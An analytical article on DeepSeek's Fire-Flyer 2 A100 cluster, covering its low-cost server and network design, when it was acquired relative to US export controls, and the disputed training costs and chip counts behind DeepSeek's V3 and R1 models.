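# DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer AI-HPC paper and the debate over Chinese computing power

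## The company, the cluster and the US chip rules

Fire-Flyer 2 is a computing cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in China. The hedge fund High-Flyer built it, and DeepSeek, the AI company High-Flyer founded in 2023, has used it for research. DeepSeek's engineers posted a paper about the cluster on the preprint server arXiv in August 2024 and presented it that November at SC24, a leading conference on high-performance computing (HPC). *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the engineering of the cluster's servers, network switches, storage and software. Its main claim is that a cluster of cheaper parts can come close to the performance of Nvidia's standard design at about half the price.

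On 20 January 2025, five months after the Fire-Flyer paper, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Baptista, a Reuters reporter, attributed the sell-off to DeepSeek's claim that it had used a fraction of the computing power of its American rivals. People wanted to know how many chips the company had, when it got them and whether it got them lawfully. DeepSeek had already described one large holding in detail in the Fire-Flyer paper, before anyone had much political reason to ask. Some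 readers took that cluster as proof that US rules came too late to prevent a head start, and others as proof that good engineering can make up for missing hardware.

Fire-Flyer 2 is a cluster of A100s, but DeepSeek reports that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on a later chip called the H800. The paper therefore does not describe the machine used to train V3, and this limits both readings.

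### High-Flyer and its two clusters

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer in 2015 as a quantitative fund, one that trades on mathematical models. High-Flyer says it took its first live stock position using a deep-learning model on 21 October 2016. That model ran on GPUs, the processors that now train and run most AI systems. Until then the fund had relied mainly on simpler models and ordinary processors. By the end of 2017 it used AI in almost all its strategies, and soon a single machine could no longer train its models.

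In 2019 the fund registered an AI subsidiary, whose engineers built Fire-Flyer 1 with 500 GPUs. A year later the cluster had 1,100 cards and had cost about 200 million yuan. High-Flyer retired it after 18 months and spent 1 billion yuan on its successor, Fire-Flyer 2. Baptista says the first cluster also used A100s, but High-Flyer's own timeline mentions only "accelerator cards", so this remains uncertain.

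Liang admitted to the Chinese journalist 于 in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that a few cards would have been enough for investing alone. He attributed the rest to curiosity about what AI could do, and said OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a great deal of computing power. CSIS gives a more practical explanation for why a trading firm would be good at building such a machine. Trading firms often own their data centres, and high-frequency traders make money by shaving tiny amounts of time off each trade, so they put serious research into unorthodox hardware and networks. CSIS adds that by mid-2022 only four other companies in China, all large technology companies, had as many of these chips.

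In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research group to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It named the group DeepSeek in May and registered it as a company in July, so accounts of the founding differ by a few months. High-Flyer funded the work itself, and Liang told 于 that venture capitalists wanted a quicker return than basic research could promise. The two companies continued to share staff and computers, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Counts of "DeepSeek's chips" therefore usually include High-Flyer's.

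### The chips and the servers

Training a large AI model is too much work for one chip, so engineers divide it among hundreds or thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. What matters most in a chip is therefore how fast it calculates and how fast it passes data to other chips. The versions Nvidia makes for China differ from the original chips mainly in one of these two speeds.

| Chip | What it is | Legal sale to China |
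|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020 to 2022 | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | An A100 with slower links to other chips | From the 2022 rules until October 2023 |
| H100 | The A100's successor, in the generation named Hopper | Never |
| H800 | An H100 with slower links and the same computing power | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | A later Hopper chip for China, much weaker for training but with more and faster memory than the H100 | Still on sale in January 2025 |

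The H20's memory makes it good at running finished models, which is a different job from training them. Patel and colleagues point out that "50,000 Hopper chips" is therefore a different claim from "50,000 H100s", though people often confused the two during the January 2025 debate.

Nvidia also sold the A100 in more than one form. The PCIe version is a card that plugs into a general-purpose slot in an ordinary server. The DGX-A100 is a complete Nvidia server in which a direct connection called NVLink joins all eight A100s at 600 gigabytes per second. High-Flyer bought the PCIe cards and put eight in each server, where at first they could exchange data only through the server's main processors. When large language models arrived, the engineers added NVLink bridges, which give the same speed but connect the cards only in pairs. Each server also has one network adapter for traffic to the rest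 of the cluster, while a DGX-A100 has nine.

So 10,000 A100s in High-Flyer's servers are less capable than 10,000 in Nvidia's, especially for models so large that many chips must constantly exchange data to work on them. An and colleagues explain that they chose PCIe cards because these were enough in 2021 for the popular models they had in mind when they designed the cluster. Those models, such as the image classifier ResNet and the early language model BERT, had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and needed little memory.

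### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022 the US government began to require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of links to other chips. Officials knew this would stop sales of Nvidia's A100 and its forthcoming H100. They expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, government sources told CSIS. They also assumed Nvidia would need several years to design a chip that fell below one of the thresholds.

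Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off a faulty part. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia made the A800 by using those fuses to slow the links on finished A100s, without reducing their processing power. The H800 needed some minor redesign in addition to the fuses. Both chips fell below the threshold for link speed, so Nvidia could ship them to China in volume without a licence.

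Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear within the government by December 2022. The Biden administration changed the thresholds in October 2023, which stopped sales of both the A800 and the H800. Until then, Chinese companies could lawfully buy hardware close to the best in the world for about a year. Nobody has published a count of what they bought. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023, but that total includes chips with little use in AI. According to CSIS, The Information reported that the A800 and H800 were so close to the original chips that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale.

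### When High-Flyer got its A100s

The A100 has a simpler legal history than the H800. High-Flyer could buy it freely until the autumn of 2022 and not at all afterwards. Baptista dates the ban to September 2022, a few weeks before the October rule. Fire-Flyer 2 therefore predates the controls entirely only if all 10,000 of its chips arrived before the ban, and published accounts differ on when they arrived.

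Most accounts place High-Flyer's build-up of A100s in 2021. Patel and colleagues write that the fund invested in 10,000 that year, before any restrictions. Baptista, who worked from High-Flyer's website and its posts on the messaging service WeChat, reports that it completed a cluster of around 10,000 in 2021. An and colleagues also date the construction to 2021 when explaining their choice of card, but do not say how many cards they had by then. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and spent 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) on two data centres. High-Flyer gives the same total for its two clusters.

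*Beyond Export Controls* (2025), a white paper from Virginia, dates all 10,000 cards to 2020. This is almost certainly wrong, because High-Flyer's cluster that year had 1,100 cards. The white paper is also unreliable elsewhere on the hardware. It states that Fire-Flyer 2 uses NVSwitch, the Nvidia component that links all the chips in a server, but An and colleagues describe bridges between pairs of chips.

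Secondary accounts credit High-Flyer with a statement that Fire-Flyer 2 had 5,000 PCIe A100s in 625 servers as of 2022, half the 10,000 reported in the paper. In a timeline entry that can be dated to 2022 by the charity donations it mentions, High-Flyer writes that it connected several 800-port switches, overcame the physical limit of "Phase I" of Fire-Flyer 2 and doubled the cluster's capacity. Consistent with this, the Fire-Flyer AI-HPC paper describes a network with two zones, each with 800 ports and about 600 servers. At eight chips per server, one zone holds roughly 5,000 chips. The lower figure therefore appears to count only the first zone, and the paper's figure the whole cluster after High-Flyer added the second.

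Liang's account is compatible with this. When Yu asked why the fund had stockpiled 10,000 GPUs in 2021, Liang answered that it had built up its supply gradually, and he mentioned 2021 only as the year High-Flyer invested in building Fire-Flyer 2.

High-Flyer's usage figures allow a rough check on when the cluster grew. The company reports 56.74 million GPU-hours for 2022, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. That is an average of about 6,500 chips running throughout the year. High-Flyer also reports that at least 96% of the cluster was busy, and at that rate 10,000 chips would have logged some 84 million hours. If the cluster went from 5,000 chips to 10,000 all at once, it did so between late August and mid-September 2022, around the time of the ban. This estimate is fragile because High-Flyer may have added the chips over many months, in which case some started work after October.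 Chips can also sit in a warehouse or on a half-finished network long after they are paid for, so High-Flyer may have bought them well before they started work.

There is strong evidence that High-Flyer bought the first half of the cluster legally. Its post *开始使用 hfai* (26 April 2022) invited outside users to apply for time on Fire-Flyer 2, months before any ban. The best evidence for the second half is the Financial Times figure, which would put the purchase, though not necessarily the installation, before the controls. None of these accounts reports any A100s reaching High-Flyer after the ban. High-Flyer therefore probably bought all or nearly all of the 10,000 while it was legal to do so, but it has not published the delivery dates that would settle the question.

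## How Fire-Flyer 2 was built for half the price

High-Flyer saved money on Fire-Flyer 2's servers and the network that joins them. Its engineers then wrote their own software to recover some of the speed lost by using cheaper hardware. An and colleagues report about 80% of the performance of a DGX-A100 cluster at half the price. Their figures support the price claim, but the 80% comes from a narrower test than "performance" suggests.

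### Servers and network

The cluster has roughly 1,250 of High-Flyer's eight-GPU servers, each with a single network adapter that carries 200 gigabits per second. Each server has a quarter of the memory of a DGX-A100 (512 gigabytes against 2,048) and half as many CPU cores. Some of the price difference therefore comes from the memory and CPUs rather than the GPUs or their links.

A server with one adapter takes up one network port, so High-Flyer needed far fewer switches than a DGX-A100 cluster would. It arranged them in a two-layer "fat tree". Servers plug into the lower switches, and each lower switch connects to every upper one. Half of each lower switch's ports connect to servers and half to upper switches, so all the servers can send data across the tree at once. A two-layer tree of switches with k ports can connect k²/2 machines. With 40-port switches, High-Flyer could connect 800 machines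 this way, but it had more than 1,400.

High-Flyer avoided the usual third layer of switches by building a separate tree of switches for each of the cluster's two zones and joining the trees with a small number of links. This works because little data has to cross between zones. Every storage server has an adapter in each zone, so a computing server can read any file over its own zone's network. The scheduling software lets only one job at a time span both zones, and only one pair of servers in that job exchanges data between zones.

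Files from storage travel over the same network as the results that GPUs send each other. Sharing the network avoids the need for a second set of switches, but a burst of file reads can hold up a training job. The engineers gave each kind of traffic its own "virtual lane" so that a queue in one does not block the others. They also fixed the routes in advance, because congestion spread further when the switches adjusted routes automatically. They turned off the network's standard congestion control because they found no settings that suited both GPU traffic and storage.

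### Where the saving comes from

An and colleagues give their prices in relative units, not in money:

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Same servers, three-layer network | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 122 | 200 | 1,320 |
| Network price | 350 | 600 | 4,000 |
| Server price | 11,250 | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 11,850 | 23,000 |

The total is 50.4% of the DGX price, a saving of 11,400 units. Servers account for 7,750 of those (68%) and the network for 3,650 (32%). Nearly all of the network saving (3,400 units) comes from having one adapter per server. The two-zone layout saves only 250 units over a three-layer network, about 2% of the total saving. High-Flyer got its low price mainly by buying a simpler server.

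The estimate for the DGX network assumes 10,000 ports, or eight per server. A DGX-A100 has nine adapters, so the estimate seems to leave out the storage network. If so, it slightly understates the price of Nvidia's design. The price table also leaves out the engineers' pay. This omission favours Fire-Flyer 2, because several dozen in-house developers wrote its software. An and colleagues call this expense a fraction of the cost of thousands of GPU servers, which is plausible at High-Flyer's scale. A buyer of 500 GPUs would have to spread the same expense over far less hardware.

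The speed figure comes from multiplying large matrices, the main calculation in AI training. A PCIe A100 performed 220 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, against 263 trillion for the A100 in a DGX. In a second format, TF32, the figures were 107 trillion and 131 trillion. An and colleagues summarise this as 83%, and elsewhere round the performance of the whole design to 80%. But matrix multiplication on a single GPU doesn't use the network, which is where the two designs differ most. The paper contains no test in which both kinds of cluster train the same model.

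If the 83% figure is accurate, a buyer would need about 12,000 PCIe cards to match 10,000 GPUs in DGX servers, so hardware cost per unit of computation falls by about 39%, not by half. The paper's claim of a 40% reduction in energy use is based on average power while training ResNet, which was 2,500 watts for a Fire-Flyer 2 server and 4,200 for a DGX-A100. Per unit of computation, the reduction is about 28%.

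An and colleagues say the whole cluster uses just over 3 megawatts, and no more than 4. The computing servers alone would draw 3.1 megawatts at 2,500 watts each. The lower figure leaves almost nothing for the switches and storage servers, so the true total is probably between the two.

### Adding up results on the CPU

The cheaper servers made one step of training much harder. When many GPUs train a model together, each usually works on a different share of the data and calculates gradients, which indicate how the model's parameters should change. The GPUs must then add up their gradients and each receive the total, an operation called allreduce. At first, Fire-Flyer 2 had no NVLink to carry this traffic, and Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, ran slowly on its servers.

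High-Flyer's engineers wrote a replacement, HFReduce, that does the adding on the server's main processors (CPUs):

1. Each GPU copies its gradients, in chunks, into the server's main memory.
2. When a chunk has arrived from all eight GPUs, the CPU adds the eight copies together.
3. The servers combine their sums over the network along a branching tree. Each server adds what it receives to its own sum and passes the result towards the root, and the total then travels back down.
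4. The CPU copies the total back to the eight GPUs.

Because the data moves in chunks, one chunk can be on the network while the CPU is still adding the next.

HFReduce sends less data over PCIe than NCCL's ring method, which passes data from GPU to GPU. In a ring of n GPUs, each unit of data makes 2n − 1 hops, and each hop uses outgoing capacity on one GPU and incoming capacity on another. Each GPU therefore carries an average of (2n − 1)/n units in each direction, or nearly two in a large ring. With HFReduce, each GPU sends a unit out once and receives it back once, so it carries one unit in each direction.

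The choice of CPU also slowed NCCL. AMD's "Rome" processors lack a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and a network adapter, and the engineers found that those transfers reached at most about 9 gigabytes per second. HFReduce avoids this limit by sending data through main memory. It also leaves the GPU's cores free to train the model, because a separate copying unit on the chip moves the data, while NCCL uses those cores for its additions.

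The engineers compared the two libraries on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, with 186 mebibytes of data. HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NCCL. These results are good evidence that HFReduce suited High-Flyer's servers, but they don't show whether it would beat NCCL on a DGX-A100, which does not have the same bottleneck.

HFReduce's heavy use of main memory limits its speed. For each unit of gradient data on a GPU, the server writes eight copies to memory as they arrive, then reads all eight and writes one sum. Exchanging sums with other servers takes three more reads and two writes, and returning the total takes two reads, for 24 memory operations in all. The memory can handle about 320 gigabytes per second in practice, so HFReduce cannot exceed 320/24, or about 13.3 gigabytes per second.

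After allowing for the network, An and colleagues expected about 12 gigabytes per second but measured just over 8. They attribute the gap to two of the eight GPUs, which share one connection to the CPU. That connection carries about 37.5 gigabytes per second, but two GPUs at full speed would need at least 54.

Moving allreduce off the GPU remains difficult. *HOCCL* (2026) describes a library that frees GPU cores from other kinds of communication, but lists allreduce among the operations the library does not naturally support. In allreduce, adding data and sending it are closely tied together, and fast versions typically run on the GPU's cores.

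### NVLink bridges and their faults

High-Flyer at first left out NVLink to save money and keep the cluster stable, since HFReduce was fast enough for the models of the time. It later added NVLink bridges between pairs of GPUs because engineers often split a single layer of a large language model across several GPUs, and the bridges made this practical within each pair. The bridges also helped HFReduce, because two linked GPUs can add their gradients together before sending them to the CPU. With the bridges, speed between servers rose above 10 gigabytes per second.

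The NVLink bridges were also the least reliable part of the GPU hardware. Over about a year, the cluster logged 12,970 GPU errors, of which 5,521 (42.57%) were NVLink errors. Most of the others were types usually caused by faulty user programs. Excluding those, NVLink accounted for about 94% of the errors, and all other GPU hardware faults accounted for the remaining 335, or roughly one a day across 10,000 chips.

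An and colleagues counted about 16 NVLink errors for every other hardware fault, which does not support their statement that NVLink errors were several orders of magnitude more common. They also compare their NVLink figure of 42.57% with another cluster, where NVLink caused 54 of 103 failures. The comparison is weak because a logged error does not always stop a job. The tables do not show whether the server price includes the NVLink bridges.

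### Software for training, storage and scheduling

HFReduce belongs to a larger set of programs that includes HaiScale, the training software. HaiScale starts adding up gradients while the GPUs are still calculating the remaining ones, which reduces waiting. It trained VGG16, an image classifier, in half the time that PyTorch, the standard software, took with NCCL. For large language models, HaiScale also staggers when the eight GPUs in a server use their one network adapter.

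The Fire-Flyer File System, or 3FS, spreads files over 2,880 solid-state drives in 180 storage servers. The adapters in those servers could send a total of 9 terabytes per second, and the engineers achieved 8 when reading. To prevent congestion, a storage server sends data only after the receiving machine signals that it can. This makes each request slightly slower but lets the network sustain a higher total flow.

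Fast storage also reduces the work lost when a part fails. A training job typically saves its state every five minutes, and each save takes a few seconds in the background, so a failure loses at most about five minutes of work.

The scheduler, HAI Platform, relies on the same ability to save and resume. It can interrupt a job when another needs the GPUs, and restart it later from the saved state. An and colleagues credit the scheduler with 99% utilisation but do not define the term, which presumably means the share of GPUs assigned to a job. A GPU assigned to a job can still spend much of its time waiting for data.

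### How well training scales

An and colleagues report parallel efficiency for two language models. This is the share of the ideal speed-up that a cluster achieves. Ideally, eight times as many GPUs would finish a training step in one-eighth of the time.

The first model is DeepSeekMoE-16B, one of DeepSeek's own. Its step time fell from 79.615 seconds on 40 GPUs to 10.71 on 320 and 6.535 on 640. These times give an efficiency of 93% on 320 GPUs but only 76% on 640, as the paper states.

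The second is LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta. Its step time fell from 64.118 seconds on 64 GPUs to 9.717 on 512. The paper gives an efficiency of 91%, but these times give a speed-up of 6.6 out of a possible 8, which is 82%. An efficiency of 91% would need a step time of about 8.8 seconds, so either a time or the percentage is wrong. Even 82% is a respectable result for servers with one adapter each.

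The LLaMA times also allow a rough estimate of absolute speed. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Each step covered 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so each GPU performed about 160 trillion operations per second on 64 GPUs and 130 trillion on 512, compared with 220 trillion in the matrix test. Some loss is normal on any cluster, and without the same training test on a DGX-A100, nobody can tell whether Fire-Flyer 2 lost more than Nvidia's design would have.

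The largest language-model test used 640 GPUs, about 6% of the cluster. The allreduce test used up to 1,440 but measured only communication. An and colleagues write that Fire-Flyer 2 supports the training of DeepSeek's language models, but they don't report how many GPUs those runs used. Their results show that the machine is efficient for jobs on several hundred GPUs, but not that all 10,000 could train one large model efficiently.

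### What DeepSeek kept

DeepSeek kept much of the software and dropped the hardware choices that had saved the most money. In 2024, An and colleagues were already planning a next server with one network adapter for each GPU, as in Nvidia's newer servers. They needed the extra adapters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. When those sub-networks sit on different servers, GPUs across the cluster have to exchange data at once, and eight GPUs sharing one adapter would be too slow.

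Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. They present Fire-Flyer as an earlier example of the same low-cost approach, but the machine is very different:

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | V3 training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 10,000 A100s on PCIe cards | 2,048 H800s in the form used in Nvidia's own servers |
| NVLink within a server | Between pairs, 600 gigabytes per second | Among all eight, 400 gigabytes per second |
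| Network adapters for GPU traffic | One per server, 200 gigabits per second | Eight per server, 400 gigabits per second each |
| Storage traffic | On the same network | On a separate network |
| Network layout | Two joined two-layer trees | Eight parallel two-layer trees |

Each GPU in the V3 cluster has 16 times the network capacity of one in Fire-Flyer 2. The extra network adapters partly make up for the H800's NVLink bandwidth, which is less than half the H100's 900 gigabytes per second.

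DeepSeek later kept the two-layer tree but connected each of the eight GPUs in a server to a different tree. With 64-port switches, one tree can serve 2,048 GPUs, so eight can serve 16,384 without a third layer. DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 GPUs, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints."

The network's estimated cost is $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer tree. That is 41% less, almost the same proportion that High-Flyer saved with its two zones. The saving matters more here because, with eight adapters per server, the network makes up a larger share of the total cost. The dollar figures come from a published costing method, not from DeepSeek's invoices. In a direct comparison on 2,048 GPUs, V3 trained as fast on the eight-tree network as on a conventional one, at about 273 billion tokens a day.

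On Fire-Flyer 2, HFReduce used the CPU to handle communication. This advantage did not carry over to V3's training, where up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 handled communication instead of calculation. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers for a separate processor to take over this work.

DeepSeek's more recent publications show the same pattern. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses servers with eight adapters for GPU traffic and a ninth for storage, on physically separate networks. The servers still read from 3FS. The system also brings back virtual lanes, because it sends stored data over the GPU network when that network has spare capacity. It reserves about 99% of the bandwidth for the model's own traffic.

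DeepSeek has also kept the scheduling idea. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its V4 models, a scheduler may interrupt any running task on its GPU cluster at any time. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built to cope with such interruptions. DeepSeek trains AI agents in isolated test environments, and the platform runs about 3 million of these a day on a group of 160 servers, loading their files from 3FS.

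## What DeepSeek's models cost and how many chips it had

In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. Its defenders say the company trained a leading model cheaply on modest hardware and reported the cost accurately. Critics reply that the figure covers a single training run, and that the company has a large stock of computing hardware and a far bigger budget. Both can be right, because one training run is only part of a laboratory's spending.

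### How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company multiplies GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which makes the model a usable assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
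| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

On the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek says it used, this comes to about 57 days. The company says the total excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", which change one part of a design to see how much it matters. The total covers only GPU time, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it did not pay this sum as a bill.

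V3's post-training also used reasoning examples from an R1-series model. The 5,000 hours in the table are very unlikely to include the time spent training that model.

The number of hours is plausible because it doesn't imply that the chips were exceptionally efficient. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is 35% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculation in an 8-bit format with twice that peak.

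*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. V3's design explains most of this difference. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training cost to V3 and estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported total. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price for computing.

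These checks depend on the model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on. Anyone can confirm the size, because DeepSeek published the model. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders cannot verify the number of tokens.

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) comes closest to an outside check on the hardware. Its researchers calculated that DeepSeek's training methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, which makes the company's account credible, but they could not confirm which chips it had used. They had no technical evidence that it had evaded export controls. They write that a proper test would require buying H800s, reproducing DeepSeek's low-level software and measuring the speed, and they suggest looking instead at indirect clues such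 as power consumption and staffing.

Amodei accepts the $6 million figure for a single run but rejects the comparison with the billions that American companies spend. He says Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes the gap severalfold rather than several hundredfold. He also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 was somewhat weaker than American models that were up to a year old when it was released, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much. By this argument, V3's low cost fit the trend, which makes the $6 million figure easier to believe and less remarkable.

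### R1 and the $294,000 disclosure

DeepSeek published no cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with the training cost in its supplementary information. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the breakdown, again at $2 an hour:

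| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours agree with the stated running times of about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 for R1 on 512 H800s. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so the $294,000 is in addition to V3's cost, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains. The two costs total about $5.87 million.

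R1 cost so little because its training involved far less text than V3's. At each step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and an automatic check rewarded the correct ones. It generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would have been about 0.2 trillion tokens, less than 1.5% of what V3 trained on.

In January 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepSeek left R1's computing needs out of the first version of the paper because they would reveal more GPUs than the company's account suggested. Amodei had guessed that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". The disclosed figure of 147,000 GPU-hours supports Amodei, since it is about 5% of V3's total, or three days on V3's cluster. However, peer review doesn't audit such figures, so this one still depends on DeepSeek's own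 reporting.

DeepSeek also writes that it used A100s to prepare for R1, in experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. It does not say how many A100s it used or for how long, and the cost table covers only H800s. A Reuters report carried by CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, called this the first time the company had acknowledged owning A100s, but An and colleagues had described 10,000 of them more than a year earlier. The R1 paper added a specific example of DeepSeek using A100s for research that the US$294,000 figure leaves out.

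DeepSeek may also have saved money by training on the output of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. The Virginia researchers thought this likely because paying people to write and rank training examples is expensive. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3's web data would have included some text written by AI. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not rule it out but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that its training method works without distillation.

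### What the training run leaves out

The $6 million price given for V3 excludes staff pay and the cost of developing new techniques. Patel and colleagues compare it to one item in a product's bill of materials. They say a team spent several months and many GPU-hours developing multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek technique that greatly reduces the memory a model needs while answering. They estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 staff, and it has reportedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million in pay.

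Heim and Huang, two policy analysts, suggest in the newsletter ChinaTalk that DeepSeek may have learned to train with few chips because it already had many, which let it test ideas by trial and error. They still call its achievement genuine and say its reported costs are consistent with past gains in efficiency. Their argument fits the A100 experiments for R1, but DeepSeek has not published the total computing time behind either model.

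Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Debrief*, a follow-up from SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek still puts research first. On its own service, the company handled many requests together, which takes fewer chips but made users wait many seconds for an answer to begin. They interpret this as a deliberate choice to keep as much computing power as possible for research. If so, the chips DeepSeek owns are a better guide to its spending than the chips it used for V3.

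### The 50,000 chips

Most estimates of DeepSeek's compute stock in early 2025 used the number 50,000, but they did not all mean the same chips:

| Who gave the number | Which chips | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in interviews | H100s | Press reports, which he later said he had summarised incorrectly |
| Heim and Huang | H800s | "Reportedly" |
| Patel and colleagues | A mix of Hopper chips | "We believe" |

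Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and say it had orders for many more H20s. If the total of 50,000 is right, the other 30,000 would have to be H20s, some of which may not have arrived. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so for training the mix would have the raw speed of about 24,500 H100s, roughly half of what "50,000 H100s" implies.

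The three versions are not independent. Amodei corrected his version in a footnote, citing SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips and adding that he could not be certain the reports were true. SemiAnalysis credits Heim as a source for one of its charts. None of the three cites a purchase record or a named informant.

The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) calls the reports of 50,000 Hopper chips "unsubstantiated" and the number of H800s unknown. It also says claims that DeepSeek worked with limited hardware are overblown. The paper is not a reliable source on the hardware itself, because it says V3 ran mainly on A100s, which contradicts DeepSeek's own report.

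US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the export controls began, but Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

The V3 figure could be true even if DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. The 2,048 H800s would be about 4% of that total, and laboratories commonly use most of their chips to run experiments, serve users and train models they never release. Amodei makes this point about American companies as well as DeepSeek.

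### SemiAnalysis's cost estimate

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They present both figures as their own analysis, name no source and refer readers to a paid model for details. Amodei puts the cost of 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion. High-Flyer reportedly spent roughly $180 million on its two A100-era clusters, about a ninth of the SemiAnalysis server estimate. The rest of that estimate depends largely on how many Hopper chips DeepSeek had.

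The gap between $5.6 million and $2.5 billion comes from counting far more chips over a much longer time, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek chose too low a rental price. If the larger figure covered 50,000 chips for four years, each chip would cost about $1.45 an hour to own and run, which is less than the $2 DeepSeek assumed.

Several sources of these numbers had money at stake. DeepSeek gains customers and recruits by appearing efficient. Amodei runs a competitor and wrote his essay to argue for stronger export controls. SemiAnalysis sells research to the finance industry, which had just lost a great deal on Nvidia's shares. Nvidia has an interest in showing that its sales to China were lawful. These interests are a reason to give more weight to figures that outsiders can recalculate, such as V3's GPU-hours, than to unsourced counts of chips, although having an interest does not make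 a source wrong.

### Could Fire-Flyer 2 have trained V3?

The 10,000 A100s are the best-documented part of DeepSeek's chip stock. Nvidia lists the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed 35% of that peak, the cluster would perform about 1.09 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would take roughly 3 million seconds, or 35 days.

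That is a best case. An and colleagues' test of DeepSeekMoE-16B, which uses about 2.8 billion parameters per token, implies roughly 24% of peak performance on 640 GPUs. At that rate, training V3 would take about 50 days, and V3 would be much harder to run on these servers than the 16-billion-parameter model.

One reason is that High-Flyer's A100s have 40 gigabytes of memory each, half as much as an H800. One copy of V3's parameters in 16-bit form takes 1.34 terabytes, which would require 34 of these cards, not counting the memory needed for gradients and intermediate results. The A100 also lacks the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used to save memory on the H800. Engineers would have to spread each copy of the model over more cards, and those cards would have to exchange more data.

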